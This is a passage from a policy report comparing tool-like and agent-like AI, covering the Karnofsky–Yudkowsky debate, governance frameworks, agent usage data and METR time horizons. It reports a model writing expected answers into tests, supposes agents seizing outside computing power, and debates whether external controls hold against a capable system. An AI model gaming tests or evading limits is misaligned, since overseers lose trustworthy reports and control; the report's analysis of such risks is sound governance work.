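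A person still has to accept the recommendation. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. This is probably the more realistic version of Armstrong's worry, since it doesn't require the tool to have any plan for itself.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input. People mostly notice the small part of software that they interact with. Yudkowsky thought that programmers include a person when human advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and that it usually isn't worth the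 trouble.

Both sides can list many examples, so counting them does little to resolve the disagreement. Yudkowsky's examples show that people are happy to let software act. But a fuel controller has a narrow job that engineers can test thoroughly beforehand, and, like most software, it has not expanded beyond the job it was given. That is a good reason to doubt that tools become agents by themselves, but it is weak evidence about whether people will build agents on purpose.

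Yudkowsky also argued that a planning tool and an agent would be much more alike internally than in their behavior. Both need a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants and a way to search for plans. Karnofsky's few lines of code went through every possible action, which is impossible for hard problems. Computer scientists took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube and that some positions need that many. A planner that could outdo those computer scientists would have to do original research and write new software.

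The tool also has to explain its plan. It might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check that the protein folds as predicted. Telling the tool to favour understandable plans gives it a new goal, which it could meet in unwelcome ways. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

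He concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a safe agent.

### Does training for results produce drive?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now leads the same institute under a new name, take the argument further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect AI systems to acquire goals as developers train them to be more effective. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, "wanting" something means reliably steering towards an outcome despite obstacles. An AI system can want things in this sense without having feelings.

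*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues that companies will end up training AI systems to be persistent, whether or not they mean to, because they want systems that solve the hardest problems. For example, a system might find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease through good intuition about drugs, but a cure for ageing would probably require a system that persists after failures, decides what it needs to know and designs its own experiments.

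The book's *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives an early example from Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When its code had to pass certain tests, the model sometimes wrote in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Nobody at Anthropic had asked for this. Yudkowsky and Soares blame training that rewards undetected cheating. The example is good evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence of a lasting goal, since a bad habit would look much the same.

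Soares had already linked long tasks to wanting in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). In the post's discussion, a participant quoted his explanation of why a tool can't print a complete plan. Each result in a biology project affects which experiment should come next, so a full plan would need a branch for every possible result. Something therefore has to keep thinking as events unfold. Even in chess, nobody can write out all the right moves before the game starts.

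Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system can be good at finding the action that maximises X without wanting X. It may maximise Y just as well if somebody asks. The danger is a goal that people can't change, and skill at long tasks doesn't prove that a system has one. Others added that people could ask the system for the next step whenever something happened, or could train it by rating each hour of its work on how sensible it looked. One participant conceded that this would be less reassuring if most of a system's ability came from heavy reinforcement learning.

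### How much of the intelligence comes from prediction?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that reinforcement learning supplies most of a model's ability. He accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't insist that every system keep a human in the loop, but he argues that tools and agents will specialise. Training a large model takes trillions of small corrections, far too many for a system that has to act and wait for the result each time. Predicting stored text is much faster. Barak compares the resulting model, which supplies most of the ability, to a forklift. A light adapter on top turns it into a chatbot or an agent. For GPT-3.5, he put text prediction's share of the training computation at 99.9%.

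Toby Ord's calculation in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* supports Barak on efficiency. If a model writes a million tokens (words or pieces of words) to complete a task and then learns only whether it passed, it gains at most one bit of information. A predictor, by contrast, gets feedback on every token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still holds a view similar to Barak's, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Predictor training is also improving quickly. Using OpenAI's data, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

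Turning a predictor into an agent no longer takes only light training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the predictor behind GPT-4o for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that later training alone drove 18 months of gains. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan showing that GPT-4o and o1 had almost equal prediction error but general capability scores of 127 and 142.5. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on the original predictor.

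Ord's figures and these results are compatible, because one bit of information about whether a plan worked can be far more useful than one bit about the next word. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) is the best attempt to separate the two contributions. Ivanov compared openly available models whose underlying predictors were equally good, and found that their capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-model frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

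Barak therefore seems right that prediction supplies much of the intelligence, but 99.9% is no longer a good estimate of its share. His argument also gives people who hope to keep AI advisory reason for concern as well as encouragement. If the predictor supplies most of the intelligence, anyone who has one can build a capable agent with comparatively little extra work.

### What a strong pull would mean for policy

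In the 2023 discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant found it surprising that AI had become so general while remaining "extremely non-agentic", which counted against the idea that general ability requires agency. Another expected agents by default and thought that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. In a parallel discussion, a commenter thought Gwern was already winning the dispute because there was so much money in agents. Agents have since spread, which fits Gwern's economic argument better than Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default.

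A government that believes the pressure to turn tools into agents is too strong to resist should prepare for agents, even if it would prefer tools. It would fund ways to monitor agents, contain their mistakes and recover from their attacks. Waiting for the market to settle on tools would probably fail, because every improvement in AI makes human review a larger share of a job's cost.

The alternative is for the law to make autonomy more expensive, for example through a licence fee, compulsory insurance or a duty to pay for damage. In the invoice example, the company removed its reviewer because other people bore most of the $10 expected loss. If the law made the company bear it, the $5 saving would no longer be worth the risk. Companies would still use agents for jobs where the benefit exceeded the full cost. A modest charge probably wouldn't deter a trading firm whose competitors were many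 times faster, so a legislature that wanted people to keep making trading decisions would have to require it.

Such a requirement would need to specify real scrutiny, because an employee in the 100-hour job could satisfy a loosely written rule by spending six minutes approving everything. The work would still run 100 times faster than before, so the company would have almost all the speed of an agent along with a signed approval to show an inspector.

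Some limits could unintentionally increase the pressure to turn tools into agents. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that a limit based on prediction error doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. As 凤凰网 reported, he also fears that developers would respond by using more reinforcement learning, which would raise the risk of unintended behaviour. A government that set only this kind of limit could end up with more of the training that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to produce drive.

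A charge on autonomy is also weaker if only some countries impose it. A company could run its agents from a country without one, and an army may refuse to make decisions more slowly than its rivals. A country that imposes the charge would still need defences against agents that others have built.

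## The view that autonomy is a matter of degree, set by how a system is used

A government would have to measure autonomy before it could charge companies for it. A third group of writers cares more about this measurement than about whether the first transformative systems will be tools or agents. Since the same model can be either a tool or an agent, depending on the setting, these writers would base rules on how people use a system, including how much it does on its own and how much damage it could do in that setting.

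CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took this view in a workshop report on AI agents. An AI system that breaks into a network by itself is more of an agent than a chatbot advising a human hacker, and a system that runs a whole company is more of an agent than a personal assistant. The report doesn't set a point at which a system becomes an agent.

### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler applied this way of thinking to superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI could become superhuman at almost every task without anyone building a single general agent. He expected a growing collection of services that each do one kind of job, and called the end result comprehensive AI services.

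His main example is translation. An excellent translation system needs broad knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, because people write about all of them. But each job is limited and ends when the system delivers the translation. If developers train the system to translate well with little computation, training won't reward computation used for anything else. Such a system could have extensive knowledge of the world without making any plans for it.

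A fixed set of services couldn't meet new needs, so Drexler treats developing services as a service too. Suppose a shipping company wants to predict which containers will arrive damaged, and no software does this. AI systems interpret the request, ask the company questions, suggest designs, build and test the software, and monitor it in use. The company gets a narrow product that can't rewrite itself, but the development services as a whole can supply almost any ability, which is what people wanted from a general agent.

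If AI gradually automates human tasks, it will also automate those of AI researchers, and better AI will then speed up AI research. In Drexler's model, this happens across a whole research industry, in which stable systems build other stable systems. He thought basic research on algorithms and training methods could go quickly with little human guidance. Applications need much more guidance, but finding out what customers want is already part of developing them.

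Drexler did not object to agents with limited jobs, such as self-driving cars. He could accept Gwern's claim that an agent beats a tool at a particular task and still maintain that a general, self-modifying agent would add too little to be worth its risks. He also acknowledged that the services could help someone build a dangerous general agent, and that researchers needed to study when a collection of services might start to behave like one.

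Developers have since built single language models that translate, write code and plan holidays, rather than a separate system for each task. This fits Drexler's point that broad knowledge can serve a narrow job, but he expected the development process to keep the job narrow. With a general model, the scaffold and its instructions often keep it narrow instead, and a customer can change those in an afternoon.

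### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want people to limit what AI does, but they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They expect that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of their work.

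They expect slow change because an ability developed in a laboratory has to pass through several stages before it affects society. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the stages with language models, a code editor built on them, individuals making simple apps with the editor, and finally a world of extremely personalised software. A company can add a new model to a product almost overnight, but a hospital that wants to rely on the product may have to retrain staff, reorganise work and wait for a change in the law. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it, and a more intelligent model wouldn't remove the obstacles to modernisation.

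In a September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their core view that the benefits and harms of AI arise when people deploy it, so society has many opportunities to intervene after a model exists. They describe this as a recommendation as much as a prediction. In their view, many limits on an AI system should lie outside it, where the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without first solving the alignment problem, and that controlling it this way doesn't look especially hard.

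Their main policy aim is resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous abilities out of most people's hands. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restrictions can delay the spread of these abilities by only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather fund two robust policies: AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic biology orders.

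Their precedent is software that searches for security flaws automatically. For years it has been far better at this than unaided people, and anyone can download it, but defenders used it to make their systems safer. They admit that the internet's early years were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to coordinate well, and that the American federal government isn't known for this.

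### A tool in the moral sense

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, goes further and says that AI is never an agent. Her essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does, which machines currently can't. She also rejects talk of "collaboration" with AI, because collaborators need a similar moral status. She thinks AI should remain a tool that serves human purposes.

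Margaryan uses "tool" in a different sense from the one used so far. A program that makes a million trades overnight while its owner sleeps is a tool in her sense, because only the owner has purposes. That is a good reason to hold the owner responsible, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether the program needs a spending limit. To decide that, the regulator needs a description of what the program can do unsupervised.

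### Four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose such a description. They rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, none of which requires a machine to have beliefs or intentions like a person's:

- autonomy, or how far the system acts without outside direction;
- efficacy, or how much it can affect its surroundings;
- goal complexity, or how well it can break a difficult goal into parts and balance them;
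- generality, or how many kinds of task it can do.

One scale wouldn't be enough, because in the paper's ratings a self-driving car scores higher than an early chatbot on three dimensions but lower on generality.

| | ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | Waymo self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2: writes answers by itself, but a person starts each task and checks the result | 4: drives by itself, and may request human help in unusual cases |
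| Efficacy | 2: affects the world only through people | 4: moves through real traffic, often with no way to undo its actions |
| Goal complexity | 3: handles complicated requests, but can't break down the hardest ones | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort on the way to a destination |
| Generality | 3: gives information and advice, translates and more | 2: drives and navigates |

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with what those surroundings are. A system that can only observe scores 0, and one with little influence inside a simulation scores 1. From there, intermediate influence adds one point and comprehensive influence adds two. Reaching the real world through people also adds one point, and acting there physically adds two.

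Under this scoring, a system that only gives advice could score 4, the same as the Waymo car, if its advice reshaped most of what an organisation does. A law that covered only systems able to act would not cover it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as rough guides whose weights may need adjusting, so two systems that score 4 aren't necessarily equally dangerous.

The ratings can then determine which safeguards a system needs. A system rated 1 for autonomy may need only a periodic review, while one rated 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advise against full autonomy unless developers have contained the system, limited its capabilities and made sure that it reliably does what people intend.

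### Rules that follow the level

British law already does something similar for cars. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws its main lesson from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Once a car is in self-driving mode, the person inside is no longer responsible for how it drives. The rules depend on who is in control at the time, so they can change during a single journey.

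Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, based on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what outside tools they can access. Developers would carry more responsibility at the higher levels, where users have little control. Some developers might then sell a level 3 or 4 agent that asks before it spends money, because a level 5 agent would have to meet a higher standard of care.

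The comparison with cars has limits, as Interface acknowledges. Britain requires official authorisation before a self-driving car can use the roads, but there is no equivalent for AI agents. The Act also had not yet been tested on the roads when the brief came out, and researchers still had no good way to measure an agent's level of autonomy.

Singapore has applied the idea to AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for them in January 2026 and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found no other formal framework devoted to agents. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

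IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do. An agent that can only read a database can't damage the data, however freely it plans its work. Human involvement ranges from approving every action, to approving only significant or critical steps, to checking records of the agent's actions afterwards. Companies should allow agents less freedom where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

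Dayos, a company that sells agents for business software, applied these ideas to its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check every step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

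IMDA also warns companies against giving one agent unrestricted access and recommends several agents with narrow roles. This arrangement resembles Drexler's services, but agents with separate roles can work against each other. For example, a customer-service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue.

### When one setting changes the level

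Dayos could move failed connections into the automatic group by removing one approval step. If a regulator had already certified the help desk, that change could make the certificate out of date within a day of being issued. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that new tools, memory or a much larger number of users can change a system's ratings even if the underlying model stays the same. They leave open how much an agent must change to count as a different one, and suggest reassessing each deployment regularly.

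A regulator could hardly do that for every office in the country. Singapore's approach gives the work to the companies that deploy agents, since they know their own settings. IMDA wants them to log every action, manage changes, and try forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. It also prefers approval steps built into the software, because a model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. If these duties were compulsory, an inspector could compare a company's logs with the level it had declared.

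This would work less well for products that millions of people configure at home. A legislature could instead classify a product by the most autonomous setting users can switch on. That would be easy to check, but it would place the same burden on a customer who approves every step as on one who lets the product act without approval.

Settings also reveal little about the goals a model learned in training. Bengio's honest predictor and a model with a hidden aim would get the same autonomy rating if they had the same permissions and supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can restrict a system without trusting its goals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes that such control is enough. The disagreement is over whether outside limits would hold against a very capable system trying to get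 past them. If they would, rules about deployment could be enough. If not, governments also need rules about how developers train models, which have to apply before anyone chooses a setting.

### Slow adoption and the pace of 2026

AI Futures Project also rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, and some figures support its position. Raji and Bashir cite a KPMG report in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Dayos retired its old help-desk system in 45 days, though it makes agents and is presumably faster than most companies.

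Narayanan and Kapoor reply that diffusion depends on how much people use a system and what they use it for, not just on whether it has been deployed. They note in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. KPMG's figures don't show how much organisations use agents, since an organisation can deploy one and give it very little to do.

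The wider economy has also changed less than the models have. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the dangers of AI may justify extraordinary government action, but he agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs. As they report in their 2026 essay, he found average economic growth, American unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

Faster technical progress, such as the sharp fall in prediction error since early 2026, doesn't count against their view either, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. This makes the view hard to test with news about models. Evidence on employment and working practices is a fairer test, and so far it mostly supports the view.

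But some people who use AI don't have to wait for an institution to change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, so their argument about misuse relies on resilience instead. AI companies are another likely exception. A company that uses its own models for research is developer, deployer and user at once, so it doesn't have to persuade an outside institution, such as a hospital, to adopt them.

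Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a self-improving AI would run into obstacles that better design can't remove, and in September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near building one. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if researchers do build one. Slow adoption may therefore give a government years to write rules for hospitals and banks, but much less time to prepare for attackers or to decide what AI companies may do with their own systems.

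## Are the most capable deployed systems tools or agents today?

The most capable AI systems on sale in 2026 are agents, or become agents when the user changes a setting, but people don't always use them that way. A lawyer may ask a chatbot about a contract and do the rest of the work herself, while an engineer may let the same model rewrite a program overnight. Product documents show what developers offer, but only usage records show how much freedom customers give these systems. The best records come from a single company.

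### What companies sell

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe 30 agents that were on sale at the end of 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept those that met several conditions. Each product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change something outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. In practice, it had to make at least three tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as "open this file") without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be usable without programming and prominent, for instance because its developer was worth at least $1 billion.

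Because Staufer and colleagues selected only agents, their list can't show what share of AI products are agents. They also left out systems that companies use only internally and agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis. The list is more useful for showing how much freedom the leading agents have.

They described that freedom with a five-level scale that also appears in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The levels depend on the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 2 the user and the agent share it, at level 3 the agent consults the user, at level 4 the user only approves, and at level 5 the user only watches.

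| Type of product | Number | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business agents, while staff set them up | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same business agents, once at work | 13 | 3 to 5 |

Business agents gain autonomy when they go into service. In HubSpot's Breeze, an employee creates an agent by filling in a template and, by default, has to approve its actions. But an agent that starts automatically, such as when a customer's record changes, can run in the background without approval. An inspector who watched only the setup would see a person making the decisions, even though the agent might later update records with nobody involved.

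Chat products can change their level of autonomy from one request to the next. ChatGPT Agent can answer a question or fill a basket on a shop's website, though it asks before paying. Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not anticipate which requests will lead to real actions. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser have less chance to correct a misunderstanding, because they can't easily step in until it has finished.

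Developers publish little about the safety of these products. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. Testing the underlying model is a poor substitute, since it can't show what happens once a company connects the model to its payment system. Developers documented no way to stop four products that run by themselves, including IBM's and HubSpot's.

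Some of these gaps may only be gaps in documentation, since a company may run safety tests without publishing them. The researchers read documents and tried demonstrations but didn't test the agents. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers offered substantive comments.

### What customers let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed study of actual use. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and uses two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own products on Claude, Anthropic's model. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the records and the researchers did not read them.

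In the sample of tool calls:

- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way;
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer;
- nearly half belonged to software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's judgments and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, the records of an agent that moderates a forum are full of human writing even though nobody is supervising the agent. Involvement "in some way" also includes much more than approving an action. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler.

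The 0.8% rate of irreversible actions is reassuring about a typical action but less so about a typical job, which may involve many actions. Suppose one agent makes 200 edits to a program, all of which an engineer can undo, and another makes a single bank transfer that can't be reversed. Only one action in 201, or about 0.5%, is irreversible, but half of the jobs include an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many steps. Even at 0.8%, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

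The study also treats any AI system with access to outside programs as an agent. It therefore counts systems that fetch and display a patient's records on request, though these are closer to tools as this report defines them. The sample excludes conversations without tool calls, so it can't show how often people ask only for advice.

In Claude Code's records, supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

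That is plausible, though the comparison may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The product's settings also mattered, since Claude Code then required manual approval by default, which Anthropic has since moved away from.

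### Why a long task is not a long run

Anthropic also timed Claude Code's turns and found that half lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% are better evidence of ambitious uses, and the threshold for that group rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. Meanwhile, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a "time horizon" of nearly five hours. These figures don't show that the model could work alone for five hours but that people stopped it after 45 minutes.

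In fact, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

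where *t* is the time an expert needs, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and *b* describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to do a job that would take an engineer five hours. METR would count this as a five-hour task, but Anthropic would record a 20-minute turn. A faster model might finish in 10 minutes, which would shorten the turn even though nobody had supervised it more closely. But an agent that watches an inbox all night runs for eight hours on an easy task.

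Neither number measures autonomy directly. Agents in METR's tests get no human help, so the time horizon indicates what they could do unsupervised. Anthropic compares this with its own records and concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. That may be true of work that is easy to check, but an agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, and few managers would let it run a payroll alone at that failure rate.

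METR released new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The same article reports that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. METR's earlier set of tasks had become unreliable for measuring models on work that takes a person more than 16 hours, and the new set includes much longer tasks.

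The growth rate is better established than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. With an error of that size, a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

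### How agents do on real work

METR's original tasks were tidier than real work. They were mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions clear enough for a computer to score the result. OpenAI studied its own researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026). The agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A horizon of a working week would suggest a much higher success rate on tasks this short.

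The average also combines very different results for different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026).

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's measure. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, he compares OpenAI's internal results with an extrapolation from METR's data. The extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real work. METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Critics have also objected that some of the tasks researchers give the agents may be impossible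 for anybody.

Other tests gave similar but less dramatic results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a task such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

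This helps explain how AI companies divide work between people and AI. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to deploy. The agents therefore have a lot of freedom within a task but little influence over which tasks OpenAI takes on.

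### Where AI still mostly advises

Evidence about other kinds of work is much thinner. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Like KPMG's figures, this figure doesn't measure how much work the agents do. Staufer and colleagues also warn that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

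A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, is more direct evidence of whether businesses delegate whole tasks. It found that agents in regular use tend to be simple and supervised by humans. Anthropic's own records are consistent with this finding outside software, where business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for only a small share of tool calls.

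The effort needed to check the work is probably an important reason. An engineer can run an agent's code to see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't. A lawyer may need almost as much effort to check a contract clause as to write one, and a mistake may stay hidden until a dispute years later. Anthropic suggests that law, medicine and finance may be slower to trust agents for this reason. If so, AI will mostly remain a tool in these fields for some time, because professionals who must check the work anyway save little by letting the system act on it.

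Each field has exceptions. On Anthropic's autonomy scale from 1 to 10, agents that retrieved medical records for someone to read averaged 3.2, while agents that traded cryptocurrency averaged 7.7. A trader can see the profit or loss soon after each trade, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades in its sample were real.

Agents can also do a tool's job. The most commonly advertised use in the Index is research and summarising information, which 12 of the 30 products offer. An agent may spend an hour opening websites and running searches, but the customer receives a report to read.

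### Dozens of agents and one proof

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, provides an extreme example. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

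Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial plan, which the company has published in Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Under the staff's direction, dozens of agents then spent 24 days rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. They produced about 43.1 million lines, or 1.8 million a day, far more than the staff could have read. Lean's kernel, the program at its core, checked every logical step, so the staff could know the reasoning was valid without reading every line.

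The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were small, such as misprints in tables, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the original articles. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the new proof had to use a different argument.

The system was clearly an agent, since it carried out a long task through a very large number of actions. But it produced information, and a mathematician who uses the proof is much like someone who takes advice from a tool, except that she is better off because she doesn't have to trust the adviser. A regulator could therefore try to supervise how the agents worked or look only at what they produced.

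Checking the output is the better way to prevent mistakes in the proof. No reviewer could have caught errors in 1.8 million lines a day as reliably as Lean. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement match what mathematicians mean, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

That check would not detect loss of control. If one of the agents had broken into another company's computers to get more processing power, the proof would still have passed. Detecting this requires someone to limit and record what the agents do while they work. Misuse requires different controls. If the task had been to design a virus, a perfect test that the design worked would have made the result more dangerous, so a regulator would have to control who may request and receive such a design.

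People can supervise the process without approving every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a similar project in which the first teams of agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others, so that each agent can choose what to prove next. An inspector could read a map like that alongside a log of every connection to the outside world. That might be enough supervision for agents that run on sealed computers and whose work has to pass a reliable automatic check. Medicine and law have nothing like Lean, so in those fields the record of how an agent reached its answer may be some of the best evidence of whether to trust it.

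### How the three views fare

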